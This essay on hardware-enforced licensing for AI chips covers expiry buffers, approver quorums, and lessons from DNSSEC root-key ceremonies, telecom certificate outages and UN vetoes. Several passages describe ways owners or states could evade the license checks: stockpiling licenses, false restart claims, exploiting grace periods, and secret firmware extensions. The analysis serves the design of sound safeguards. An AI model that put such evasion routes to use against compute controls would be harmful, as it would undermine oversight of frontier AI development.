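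A chip can give warning without a grace period by reporting its remaining allowance every hour, so the hospital's technicians could have notice by day two of a seven-day license. In practice people ignore messages like that, and a server that suddenly takes 20 seconds per report during a grace period is harder to ignore. The grace period also reveals faults that nobody noticed, such as a renewal script that failed silently.

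Logging gives approvers some control over what happens during the grace period. A chip could record what it ran after expiry, and approvers could ask for the record before renewing the license. Petrie suggests as future work that each security block in his hardware design could attest to the computations it had allowed, which would make the record hard to fake. Logs restrain owners who expect to apply again, but smugglers and developers who have already decided to break with the approvers have no reason to care about them.

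Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause with a review and due process, partly because an instant kill switch would invite people to manipulate the vote. A grace period could give time for the review, but in their version the agent stops during the review. That is probably right for a developer suspected of something dangerous, but the hospital should be able to keep working until the review is finished.

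### Clocks and cycle counters

A chip can use a clock or a counter to tell when a license has run out. V is measured in calendar time with a clock and in work done with a counter, so a license that uses a counter can last far longer than the approvers intended.

Petrie chose clock cycles for his firmware design because every AI chip can count them and because they come closest to measuring time in use, which makes regulation simple. The design only needs to switch chips on or off, so it doesn't matter that a cycle used to process an X-ray counts the same as one used to train a frontier model.

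A FLOP budget set separately for each chip has the same limitation, though it seems better suited to limiting training. To interrupt any run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 chips, approvers have to give each chip no more than 10²⁰ FLOP, which lasts 3.3 days at the speed assumed above. The hospital's eight chips would use up the same budget just as quickly at full speed, even though together they had done less than a ten-thousandth of the work.

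Counters help honest owners in an outage because an idle chip uses none of its allowance. A hospital server that is busy for eight hours a day could make an allowance of seven days' continuous use last 21 days. The hospital could also ration the allowance, for example by using the server only for emergency cases until the approvers came back.

Petrie and Aarne point out that the same feature lets an owner secretly save up running time by renewing licenses while the chips sit idle, then use it later. They suggest that approvers require usage reports. A license that expires by clock time prevents this without any reports, because the license runs out whether or not the chip is used.

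To use a clock, the chip has to keep time while it has no power, which normally requires a small battery that the owner can physically access. If the chip instead took the time from signed messages, it would depend on the owner to deliver them, and the owner could make its clock run a month behind by delaying each message by a month. Counters are therefore easier to secure, although clocks are easier for approvers to reason about.

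The combined license of Chandra and colleagues gets most of the benefit of both a budget and a time window. The budget limits how much a refused owner can compute, and the window cancels any unused budget on a set date. If an owner managed to slow the clock, the budget would still run out. The drawback is that the hospital could no longer stretch its allowance past the end of the window.

### Stockpiling

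A chip with Petrie's firmware can move straight to its next unused license, so seven stored one-day licenses protect against an outage about as well as one seven-day license. In the formulas above, V is the total license time the chip holds, regardless of the length of each license.

That makes V hard to control, because an owner can keep requesting licenses without using them. Petrie calls this stockpiling and warns that it would let owners keep running their chips after approvals stopped. Suppose the developer leaves half its cluster idle for 26 weeks and collects a weekly license for each idle chip. Those 50,000 chips then hold 1.3 million chip-weeks of permission, as much as the whole 13-week run on 100,000 chips needs. They could do all that work after a refusal, though it would take half a year.

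Stockpiling licenses doesn't create computing power, because the developer gives up a week on a chip now for a week on the same chip later. Leaving 50,000 of the world's most expensive processors idle for half a year is a very costly precaution. Only an owner who expects a refusal and cares most about getting past it would do this, and that description fits a government preparing to leave a treaty much better than it fits a company.

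Petrie's countermeasure is for approvers to ask for proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. He doesn't spell out the steps, but with the attestation that existing chips already offer, it could work like this:

1. The approvers give each chip a starting stock, for example seven one-day licenses.
2. When the owner asks for more, the chip produces a report with the ID of the last license it used and signs it with its private key.
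3. The approvers check the signature against the key that the manufacturer registered for that chip.
4. They issue only as many licenses as the chip has used.

A chip then never holds more than seven days of licenses, so an owner who is refused new ones can keep running it for at most seven days. If an owner claims that a chip was lost in the mail, that chip can hold at most the seven days it had when it disappeared. Petrie rates this check as only of medium importance, below protecting the firmware from modification. That makes sense if the aim is to stop smugglers, but the check is essential if approvers want to be able to pause frontier development, because a chip that can store any number of short licenses can keep running long after approvers stop issuing them.

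The random nonces in the main version of the 2025 hardware design prevent owners from storing licenses, but owners could still accumulate running time. Petrie specifies no maximum for a block's counter, so an owner who got two one-day licenses in a day would have two days of allowance. The approvers could refuse to sign more than one license a day, but a chip that restarts loses its allowance and needs a new license at once, so an owner could falsely claim restarts to get extra licenses.

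The approvers could not easily check those claims. The main security blocks hold only a public key, so they contain no secret for an attacker to extract, but they also can't sign a report about their own counters. Some other part of the chip would have to do it. A simpler fix would be for each license to set the counter to a fixed amount instead of adding to it. Falsely claiming a restart would then add no running time, because a chip could never hold more than one license's worth.

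### Restarts

Everything so far assumes that the power stays on. A restart resets every counter in the hardware design to zero, so the guarantee of V − R covers only chips that run without interruption.

Machines in large clusters often restart because of repairs, updates and crashes. If 1% of the developer's chips restarted on an average day, about 6% of the cluster would be unusable by the end of a six-day outage, and operators would have to reconfigure the run to work without those chips. They would probably also postpone all maintenance, including security patches. A storm that cut both the power and the network would be much worse, because it could shut down every chip on the site and prevent them from renewing their licenses.

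The firmware design handles power cuts better. When the chip loses power, it loses the rest of the current license's allowance but keeps its unused licenses, so a chip with three stored licenses can survive three power cuts. It can't save a partly used allowance because that would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't. Otherwise, the owner could copy the memory while the allowance was full, run the chip for six days and then restore the copy.

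Restarting a chip could lose almost a week of the example 10¹⁵-cycle license, but at most a day of a one-day license. However, the chip has to record each license it uses, and the safest place to do that is in eFuses, tiny fuses that it can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that current chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare eFuses. If each license uses one fuse, making 100 fuses last for a chip's five-year life would require licenses that average at least 18 days, while daily licenses would need almost 2,000 fuses. The lack of spare fuses could therefore push licenses on existing hardware toward several weeks, even if approvers preferred shorter ones.

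One of Petrie's alternative security blocks has a similar limit. Instead of cryptography, it uses a list of 10,000 secret bits that it shares with the approvers, and each license reveals 50 of them. To keep enough of the list secret, Petrie proposes monthly licenses and allows for about 100 over five years. Monthly renewals would use 60, leaving 40 for restarts, or about one every six and a half weeks. A chip in a building with unreliable power could use up those 40 long before it wore out.

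Another variant of the hardware design would make stored licenses possible. Its blocks build each nonce from their own ID and a counter in permanent memory, with no random number. Approvers could therefore predict the next few nonces and sign licenses for them ahead of time, and the owner could load one after a power cut. Petrie offers the variant as protection against faulty random number generators and doesn't mention this use. It would make stockpiling possible again, and it would work only if every block on the chip could accept a license signed in advance. Petrie recommends mixing several types of block so that a single flaw can't defeat them all.

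Using a grace period to protect chips from power cuts seems easier but creates a loophole. If a chip could run for 21 days whenever its counter was at zero, a thief could restart it every three weeks and never need a license. Designers could prevent this by letting the grace period begin only if the chip had accepted a valid license since it was last switched on, but then it would not help after a power cut. Alternatively, the chip could blow a fuse each time it started a grace period without a license, which would allow only a few such periods in its life, but a stolen chip would get them too.

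## When approvers are offline

A buffer only helps if enough approvers come back before it runs out. That depends on how many of them have to sign, how long they tend to be away, and whether one event can make several of them unavailable at once. We assume for now that every approver would sign if the request reached them, because refusal is a different problem that better communication links won't solve.

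### The chance of reaching a quorum

Suppose that each of n approvers is reachable a fraction p of the time, and that their absences have nothing to do with one another. The chance that at least k of them can sign at a given moment is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i approvers out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly i approvers are reachable.

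If five approvers are each reachable 95% of the time, independently of one another, a rule requiring all five to sign can be met about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If four signatures are enough, the chance that exactly four approvers are reachable (5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05) adds about 20 percentage points, for a total of 97.7%. If three are enough, another two points bring the total to 99.9%.

The 95% is only a round number. That availability would be poor for a server but perhaps good for a committee of officials who read every application.

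Chips can keep running without a quorum until their licenses expire, so the length of each absence matters as much as the total. An approver who is reachable 95% of the time might be away for 72 minutes every day or for 18 days in a row. Seven-day licenses renewed daily give chips a six-day buffer. With that buffer, five approvers who were each unreachable for 72 minutes a day would never cause a lapse, even if all five had to sign. If each instead took one 18-day absence at a different time of year, requiring all five signatures would stop the chips for 11 or 12 days on five occasions, about two months in all. A 3-of-5 quorum would always be available, because no more than one approver would be away at a time.

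The formula also assumes that absences are unrelated, but they are often related. Several approvers may run their signing servers at the same cloud provider. Officials in many countries stop work in the last week of December. A war can close offices, cut cables and call staff away in several countries for months, longer than any license length in the chip papers. The December holiday is the easiest to handle because approvers know the date and could issue longer licenses beforehand.

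The table shows how much a shared cause can matter. In the last column, a single failure makes all five approvers unreachable 1% of the time. Each approver is absent less often for other reasons, so each is still reachable 95% of the time.

| Signatures needed | No quorum, unrelated absences | No quorum, with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% of the time (83 days a year) | 19.4% (71 days) |
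| 4 of 5 | 2.3% (8 days) | 2.5% (9 days) |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% (10 hours) | 1.06% (93 hours) |

The shared failure slightly helps the unanimous quorum, because overlapping absences waste fewer days, but it makes the 3-of-5 quorum about nine times less reliable. Adding approvers does not help much if they use the same cloud provider. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 would cut the time lost to unrelated absences from ten hours a year to about 17 minutes, but the 88 hours from the shared failure would remain. Approvers with different hosts, in different countries, help more than additional approvers who resemble the first five.

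### Getting a license to the chip

Some outages affect only the connection between the approvers and the chip. Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices for these cases.

The amounts of data are small. If each chip sends 10 kilobytes of nonces, as in the last section, the hospital's eight chips send 80 kilobytes. A signature of the kind Petrie proposes is normally 64 bytes, four times the size of a nonce, so about 320 kilobytes come back. A satellite phone at 2,400 bits per second could carry both in about 22 minutes. The developer's 100,000 chips would exchange about five gigabytes, which would take a little over an hour to send at 10 megabits per second, or could be carried on a cheap memory stick.

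If licenses use nonces, a courier has to take the nonces to the approvers, wait for the signatures and bring them back. A two-day round trip fits inside a six-day buffer, but if a chip restarts during the trip, it will probably generate new nonces, and the licenses signed for the old ones will no longer match. Licenses that use serial numbers only have to travel from the approvers to the chips. Approvers could even broadcast them to everyone by satellite, since each license works on only one device.

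Sites with no internet connection can receive such licenses through one-way data diodes, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. A diode protects the owner's secrets but does not help when the approver's servers are down.

To keep issuing approvals during an outage, approvers need somewhere else to sign. Petrie recommends backup keys in case someone destroys the originals. These keys could also be used during an ordinary outage if each had its own signing equipment and trained staff, but a key stored in a bank vault would have to be retrieved first.

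### The internet's root key in 2020

The closest real example of approvers who were willing but unable to meet comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses of computers. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a server looking up a name check that nobody has altered the answer. The signatures form a chain that ends at a single master key for the root zone, the file at the top of the system. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA unit.

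Davies, who runs IANA's services, describes in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) how IANA protects the root key-signing key (KSK). Two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, keep the key inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign without revealing it. About four times a year, a group meets at one of the sites for a "ceremony" to sign the working keys for the next quarter. A normal ceremony needs three of the seven volunteers attached to that site, who live around the world to make collusion difficult.

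The system fails closed. If nobody holds a ceremony, the signatures eventually expire, and every server that checks them starts rejecting genuine answers.

ICANN had planned its 40th root KSK ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. The day before, staff went to replace the lock on a safe and could not open it. The lock indicated that the combination was right, but the bolt did not move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and triggered the lock's defenses against drilling. Staff worried about finishing before the volunteers had to fly home, because they did not know when the group could meet again. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, told the community that the ceremony might move to Virginia, where there is a complete replica of the site. It took place in El Segundo, four days late.

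The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that ICANN's key-signing ceremony was delayed for the first time in ten years and that ICANN paid for three extra hotel nights for everyone. No users lost service, because the ceremony was to sign keys for April to June and ICANN still had about seven weeks before it needed them. Chips with a six-day buffer would have kept running through the same delay with two days to spare.

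The pandemic was much harder. The next ceremony, set for 23 April in Culpeper, was to sign keys for July to September. On 31 March, Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that some volunteers had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government or company restrictions, that others had no flights available, and that IANA did not have high confidence of reaching its normal quorum.

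The formula can be misleading because it assumes that absences are independent. If each of the seven volunteers could attend 95% of the time, and their absences were unrelated, the chance of getting fewer than three would be about six in a million. With four ceremonies a year, that would happen about once in 40,000 years, but ICANN faced such a shortage after ten years.

ICANN (2020), in the minutes of a special board meeting on 16 April, set out four options, from best to worst:

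- **A.** Hold the ceremony as planned.
- **B.** Use only people based in the United States. Exactly three of the Culpeper volunteers lived there, so one illness would be enough to stop it.
- **C.** If B could not happen by 8 May, use only staff around Los Angeles, without the required volunteers in the room.
- **D.** If C could not happen by 19 June, stop signing the root zone.

Under option D, ICANN would have had less than two weeks to persuade the operators of lookup servers all over the world to switch off signature checking before the old signatures expired in July. This would have turned a fail-closed system into a fail-open one. ICANN expected a high risk of widespread outages, because it could not ensure that everyone complied, and feared that the episode would destroy trust in DNSSEC. Owners of licensed chips would not have this option, because letting them switch off the license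 check would largely defeat the purpose of licensing.

ICANN chose option C and held the ceremony in El Segundo on 23 April. Four of the seven volunteers sent their safe deposit box keys in tamper-evident bags to four ICANN employees in Los Angeles. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people were in the building. The volunteers followed by video and could interrupt.

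The group also signed nine months of keys instead of the usual three. ICANN's *Board Technical Committee (BTC) Meeting* (2020) records that staff first planned on six months but moved to nine after community feedback, as a compromise between signing too far ahead and underestimating the pandemic. ICANN kept the extra signatures and released them one quarter at a time. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* (2020) shows that in December the board renewed the arrangement for 2021, again with nine months of signatures.

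Nobody lost service this time either, but security was weaker. Until couriers returned the keys to the volunteers, everyone holding them worked for the same organization in the same city, which is what the volunteers are there to prevent. Davies calls the dispersal of roles around the world "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". ICANN could bring the roles together because the volunteers trusted its staff, had an auditor watching remotely and could see everything on a live stream. Governments that set up a quorum because they distrust one another would be much less willing to send their keys to a rival's office, so gathering the keys in one place probably would not work for an international chip regime.

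Signing in advance carries over better. Approvers could meet in person, sign nine months of weekly licenses with serial numbers, lock them up and release one batch a week. Unlike with a single nine-month license, an owner whom the approvers later refuse would have at most a week left. But because the quorum would already have signed all the licenses, whoever guards them could release them without asking anyone, and thieves would have a strong reason to steal them. On the assumptions in the last section, nine months of licenses for the developer's cluster would cover about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

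Petrie's main hardware design rules out such a stock, because approvers can't sign its nonces in advance. A scheme like the one used in the DNS could get around this. There, a master key signs sets of working keys, each valid for a limited time, and the working keys sign the root zone every day. Approvers could likewise meet each quarter to sign a temporary key for an automated server, which would answer nonces day and night. Each chip would check the approvers' signature on the temporary key and the server's signature on the license. Human absences would matter only once a quarter, but the server's operator could decide alone in between.

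The second site was essential in April 2020, because staff who lived in Los Angeles couldn't reach Culpeper. Yet Davies doubts that more sites would clearly help. They cost money and need staff, and rotating ceremonies among them would leave each one idle for longer, with more time for equipment to decay or an intruder to go unnoticed. Another idea was a standby key, kept apart from the main one so that the same disaster couldn't disable both. Davies leaves open how ICANN would keep such a key secure.

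ICANN had designed its sites so that staff could sign without the volunteers in a disaster, but Davies admits it had not worked out in advance exactly when they were allowed to. It revised its formal rules on 6 April, 17 days before the ceremony. A regime whose chips stop after a week would have to decide when staff may sign alone before the first outage.

### The certificate that expired inside O2's network

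At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 had a lapse that nobody there expected, unlike the DNS root's near-lapse, which everyone could see coming. According to the telecoms regulator's decision, Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the fault lay in software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson that tracks phones as they move around the network. Ericsson had hardcoded a security certificate, a signed credential with an expiry date, into the program itself. When the certificate expired, the software failed.

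The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers and those of smaller companies that use its network. O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours. O2 then restored service in stages, because bringing everyone back at once could have overloaded the network. 2G and 3G data services returned by 21:30, and 4G was fully restored at 03:12 the next morning.

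The same fault hit SoftBank in Japan nine minutes after it hit O2. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) dates its outage from 13:39 Japanese time and reports that carriers in 11 countries were affected. A presentation published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications puts the number of affected lines at about 30.6 million. SoftBank's switching centers in eastern and western Japan backed each other up, but they ran the same software, so both failed. Its engineers first disconnected transmission equipment, which didn't help, and took two and a quarter hours to trace the problem to the switches. Meanwhile, phones fell back to 3G and overloaded that network too. Service returned after 4 hours and 25 minutes.

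O2's system failed closed, though nothing in Ofcom's account suggests that anyone chose that behavior. Euronews' *O2 to compensate customers with phone credit after data outage* (2018) reports that O2 credited monthly customers with two days of charges and planned a 10% discount on top-ups for prepaid customers. ITPro's *O2 outage* reports that O2 would seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson. Ofcom found no breach by O2, partly because Ericsson had never told O2 about the hardcoded certificate, and O2's tests of new software were not designed to catch such an error.

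The case is only indirect evidence about offline approvers, because the operators did not know there was anything to renew. It is better evidence about simultaneous lapses. The same thing could happen to licensed chips if a hidden firmware certificate expired everywhere at once, or if millions of licenses had the same end date. Approvers could avoid a shared end date by giving licenses different ones. Licenses that count clock cycles would expire at different times without any planning, because owners use their chips at different rates.

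SoftBank recovered by going back to an older version of the software, but that may not work for licensed chips. Secure chips often have rollback protection, which blocks older firmware so that an owner cannot restore a version with a known weakness. A licensed chip would need that protection, so after a firmware fault its owner would have to wait for the manufacturer to write, test and sign a new version. The manufacturer's absence could then stop the chips too. A clear error message would at least shorten the search for a fix, which took O2 12 hours, and Petrie's firmware design already includes a message requesting new licenses.

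### Browsers that carried on

Web browsers have used the opposite default. When a browser opens a secure site, the site presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust to confirm who runs which site. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. For years browsers could check for revocation by querying the authority's server through a protocol called OCSP. Those servers were sometimes slow or down, and the login pages of hotel networks often blocked the query, so most browsers accepted the certificate if they got no reply.

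That check failed open, so an attacker could get past it by blocking the query. This was easy, because using a stolen key usually requires a position on the network between the victim and the real site. Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, made this argument in 2012, when Chrome was replacing routine online checks with a list of revoked certificates that Google sent out with updates. The harm is hard to put in money, because victims of an impersonated site rarely find out. For years, failing open let users keep browsing during outages at certificate authorities, but it gave them very little protection from stolen keys.

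The industry has since moved toward shorter certificate lifetimes so that revocation matters less. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, shut down its OCSP servers in August 2025 and now offers certificates that last about six days. An expired certificate mostly fails closed, since the browser shows a full-page warning, but visitors can often click past it.

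This history supports the reasoning behind expiring chip licenses. A check that passes when no response arrives would be even weaker on a chip than on the web, because a chip's owner always controls its connection, while a web attacker controls the victim's only some of the time. The six-day certificates also suggest that software can handle renewals this frequent without people having to remember them. A site that renews its six-day certificate every three days has a guaranteed buffer of about three days, half that of a chip with a seven-day license and daily renewal.

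The web's reliability is harder to copy for chip licensing. A website needs a signature from only one certificate authority, and if that one is down, the site's operator can go to another. If five authorities were each reachable 95% of the time and their outages were independent, all five would be unreachable at once about 0.00003% of the time. A chip regime could match this availability by accepting a license from any single approver, but an owner would then need to persuade only the most lenient one.

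## When approvers disagree

An approver that is online and fully staffed can still decline to sign. Satellite links and backup keys don't help in that case, and the license lapses just as it would in an outage. But an approver that refuses can demand something in return for signing, and the refusal may last until someone meets the demand.

Researchers have done little work on this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has built a prototype of cryptographic approval for training runs, and its open questions include how to choose signatories and what to do when one doesn't respond. Petrie leaves approval by several parties to future work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. Aarne and Petrie give the most detailed treatment,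 in an appendix on the possible signing rules for flexHEG devices.

### The basic flexHEG arrangement

The appendix deals with rules that apply to every device, so a refusal to sign affects all chips everywhere and not just one owner's. The basic configuration works like this:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public key of each approver in the device's guarantee processor. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states.
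2. When the approvers agree on new rules, each of them signs the new firmware version. The device installs it only if it finds a valid signature from every one of them.
3. The version states its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock on the device counts it down.
4. Before the time runs out, the approvers sign a successor. If they can't agree on one, a smaller share of them, such as a majority, can sign a lifetime extension, which prolongs the current rules without changing them.
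5. A device that receives neither locks down, or falls back to its baseline ruleset if it has one.

The check in steps 2 and 4 takes only a few lines of code. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the device computes a short fingerprint of the firmware file and goes through the signatures on it. It counts only valid signatures from parties on its list, at most one per party, and accepts the update as soon as it has k of them. The code has no way to record a vote against an update, so an approver who objects has the same effect as one who doesn't respond.

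The device has to distinguish extensions from updates. Petrie and Aarne allow updates to change who may approve later updates. If three approvers out of five could sign an ordinary update, they could use it to remove the other two. So the device must let the smaller group change only the expiry date.

Requiring every approver to sign new rules protects against abuse, because no group of states can use the chips to pursue its own politics. It also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules become. Adding approvers strengthens both effects and slows negotiations. Aarne and Petrie therefore assume a small set of approvers, and suggest that smaller states could join as a bloc that shares one signature.

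### What one refusal can do

Suppose step 4 is removed and three blocs must all sign. Bloc A has 60% of the world's licensed chips, bloc B has 30% and bloc C has 10%. Each version of the rules lasts 90 days. The blocs disagree about a new limit on training runs, and C refuses to sign anything. On day 90, the developer's 100,000 chips stop, and so does the hospital's X-ray server, although the blocs had no disagreement about X-rays.

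C's own chips stop too, but for every chip that C idles at home, it idles nine elsewhere. C therefore loses less by holding out than A or B would, and can demand a lot for its signature, such as money, access to the best models, or something unrelated to AI. It can do this four times a year. Aarne and Petrie expect that without extensions the system would be generally unstable, and that approvers could extract excessive concessions from one another.

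In their worst case, an approver, C, finds a flaw in the firmware, secretly removes the restrictions from its own chips, and then refuses to sign. Every other bloc's chips lock down while C's keep running, so C gains a near-monopoly on computing without breaking into any foreign data centers. With majority extensions, A and B can prolong the current rules by themselves, so C's refusal doesn't lock down anyone's chips.

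C still keeps its veto over new rules. If A and B learned what it had done, they would want to loosen the rules on their own chips, which requires C's signature. Their chips could remain under limits that no longer apply to the rival they fear most. They could build new chips without the restrictions, but that is slow. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of being stuck this way could by itself make rules embedded in chips unacceptable to many key states.

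It might help to require different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update, an option Petrie and Aarne describe. A new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing one number within a fixed range might need a smaller majority. If the limit on training were such a number, A and B could raise it without C. They could also lower it without C, which C would presumably have considered before agreeing to the scheme.

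### How many refusals block a signature

If k of n approvers must sign, a group can block by refusing when fewer than k are left:

Refusals that block = n − k + 1

| Signatures needed (k) | Refusals that block, three blocs | Refusals that block, five approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | – | 2 |
| 5 | – | 1 |

Blocking a k-of-n approval takes n − k + 1 refusals, one more than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two refusals still leave three approvers who can sign.

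The slip matters if states negotiate for votes. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which states have different numbers of votes and new rules need a supermajority instead of everyone's consent. Suppose there are ten votes and new rules need eight. A state needs three votes to block a rule, because if it has only two, the other eight are enough to pass it. If three great powers each held three votes and a bloc of smaller states held the tenth, each great power could block new rules alone, but the smaller states could not.

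A great power would insist on that third vote because the others might collude. No known mechanism guarantees that the rules will be neutral, so a majority could write a rule that slows the type of chip or model that one state mainly uses. It might do this over a political quarrel, or to make the leading developer share its technology. Some states might accept the risk. If nobody knew who would be ahead in ten years, they might value the power to restrain a runaway leader more than protection from being restrained themselves. I doubt the current leader would agree.

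The formula also applies to licenses for individual chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a license from any one of several major states, so that an owner's chips could be disabled only if all of them refused. But this would weaken one of the best uses of licensing. If a government says that 20,000 of its chips have gone missing, its rivals will wonder whether the chips are in a secret data center. A reliable way to refuse those chips a license would reassure the rivals, but a government whose own signature is enough could license the chips itself.

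### Secret extensions

Making extensions easy creates a new way to cheat. Suppose researchers discover that a training method is dangerous, and five approvers all sign rules that ban it. The next day, one of them signs an extension for the old rules and loads it onto the chips in one of its data centers. If an extension needs only one signature, the chips will accept it, because they can't detect newer rules that nobody has loaded onto them. That approver then keeps using the banned method after the other four have installed the ban and stopped.

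Everyone signed the new rules, so anyone who also signs the secret extension has signed two conflicting things. The number of approvers who must cheat therefore equals the number of signatures an extension needs. The table's left-hand column gives that number, and the other columns give the number of refusals that would lock every chip. With five approvers and a threshold of one, cheating is very easy because one approver can do it alone, and hostage-taking is almost impossible because all five would have to refuse. A threshold of five reverses this, and a threshold of three requires three approvers for either.

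Aarne and Petrie's simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, but this works less well when there are few likely approvers. With three blocs and a threshold of two, any two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third, or secretly extend the old rules together and leave the third under the new ones. No threshold protects a bloc from both. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome the power to refuse, since a group could use it to demand more safety or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

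A majority seems a sensible place to start, but I would lean slightly above it where there are enough approvers, because a refusal happens in public and other governments can put pressure on whoever is responsible, while a secret extension may never come to light. Requiring four of five would let any two approvers lock every chip, which is tolerable only if hospitals and other ordinary users have a fallback.

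The second remedy combines attestation of the firmware version with rollback protection. An approver that had kept its data center on the old rules would have to refuse to provide the attestations or explain why it couldn't. Aarne and Petrie expect it to say that some chips were lost in transit. If a bloc owns two million chips and reports 1% of them missing, that is 20,000, equal to a fifth of the developer's cluster. Rollback protection also has no effect on a chip that never installed the new version.

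The third remedy would make conflicting signatures impossible. Each approver would keep its private key inside a device like the guarantee processor. The device would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed, keep a record of its past signatures, and never sign both an update and an extension that overlap. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

The details look hard, partly because the approver is the party that wants to cheat, and it would have the signing device in its own building for years. Breaking into one device once might be easier than breaking into thousands of AI chips. Approvers also need a second place to sign from, as the 2020 troubles with the internet's root key showed. If two devices hold the same key and don't share a record of what they have signed, one can sign the new rules while the other signs the extension. If they must share a record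 before signing, the backup may not work in the disaster it is there for.

A partial remedy that is not on Aarne and Petrie's list is for licenses to name the oldest firmware version still allowed. With seven-day licenses, a chip on the old rules would stop within a week of the ban, even if it held an extension, unless its owner also got a license that permitted the old version. This would also help when no approver cheats. Approvers might sign a 30-day extension because talks had stalled, then reach agreement two days later. Without such licenses, owners who preferred the old rules could keep them for another 28 days. But the licenses would only help against a cheating approver if they needed a quorum of their own, and that quorum would have to sign every week. Approvers would then have 52 chances a year, instead of four, to demand concessions by refusing to sign.

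### The case for a veto

Some people would call a refusal that stops everyone the purpose of the design, though we have so far counted it as a fault. Aarne and Petrie present this view under the heading "Embracing Veto Power". If frontier development could have irreversible effects on the whole world, perhaps it should go ahead only while all the major parties consent. On this view, nobody should take the next step when governments can't agree whether it is safe.

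*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly considers chips that slow down or stop without ongoing approval, an arrangement it describes as "akin to distributing a veto". It counts this as an advantage because a diverted chip would not be useful.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* aims to stop training runs above a certain amount of computing. Under its licensing scheme, a chip has to check in with an authority, digitally or through people, to renew its computing budget. Approval could be automatic in normal times. The authority could refuse if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, if its owner had links to a banned party, or if new export controls applied. Because the authority could also refuse everyone, the paper describes offline licensing as a controllable pause button that works even on chips already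 in service.

That proposal gives the button to a central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body. A regulator can decide on its own, but the members of a treaty body may disagree about whether to press it. If renewing the licenses requires every member's consent, any one member can start a pause by refusing. If it requires a majority, such as 3-of-5, three members have to refuse. A member who believes that a catastrophe is weeks away will much prefer the rule requiring unanimous consent.

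Lifting the pause takes as many signatures as renewing the licenses did, so under the unanimous rule one member could keep the pause going for as long as it liked, even if the other four were satisfied that the danger had passed. That member might sincerely disagree about the risk, or it might be several years behind in AI and want time to catch up. The others could not easily tell which, and the member itself might not be entirely sure.

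A serious reply is that a state that is falling behind can do worse than refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie worry that a militarily strong country that is losing ground in AI might feel pressure to use its weapons while they still give it an advantage. A lasting say over what its rivals build could remove that pressure. If so, the leading country would be accepting some delay in return for a lower risk of war.

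The veto is also much easier to defend if it covers only research and development. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting the veto on R&D chips and giving deployment chips a baseline ruleset that blocks R&D. The hospital's server would then keep running during any dispute, and only the developer would have to wait. An approver who refused would lose most of its leverage over daily life but keep its leverage over frontier training, which is the leverage the argument from consent supports.

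Training and inference are hard to separate because the same accelerators do both. Developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt many problems and learn from the attempts that succeed, and making the attempts is inference. If a rule let deployment chips run any amount of inference, developers could use them to make these attempts during a pause. They would still need unlocked chips to update the model, but fewer of them.

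### Two defaults in the Security Council

No group of states has ever shared signing power over chips, but the United Nations Security Council has long experience with both measures that lapse unless renewed and measures that stay in force until lifted. A resolution needs votes in favor from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it by voting against. Two disputes show what happened when the default favored one side or the other.

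The first concerned North Korea. Since 2009, a panel of eight experts had investigated violations for the Council's sanctions committee. The panel's mandate ran out each spring unless the Council renewed it. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted to renew, China abstained and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The American representative said the Council had renewed the mandate unanimously for 14 years and the panel had recently begun reporting on Russia's own violations. Russia's representative called the panel a weapon of the West and its findings biased and trivial.

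Russia could end the North Korea sanctions panel with a single vote because the panel's mandate needed renewal. It could not end the sanctions that way because they had no expiry date. Removing them would have required nine votes and no veto from Washington, London or Paris. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* explains that the panel's mandate ended on 30 April, but the committee continued and states still had a legal duty to enforce the sanctions.

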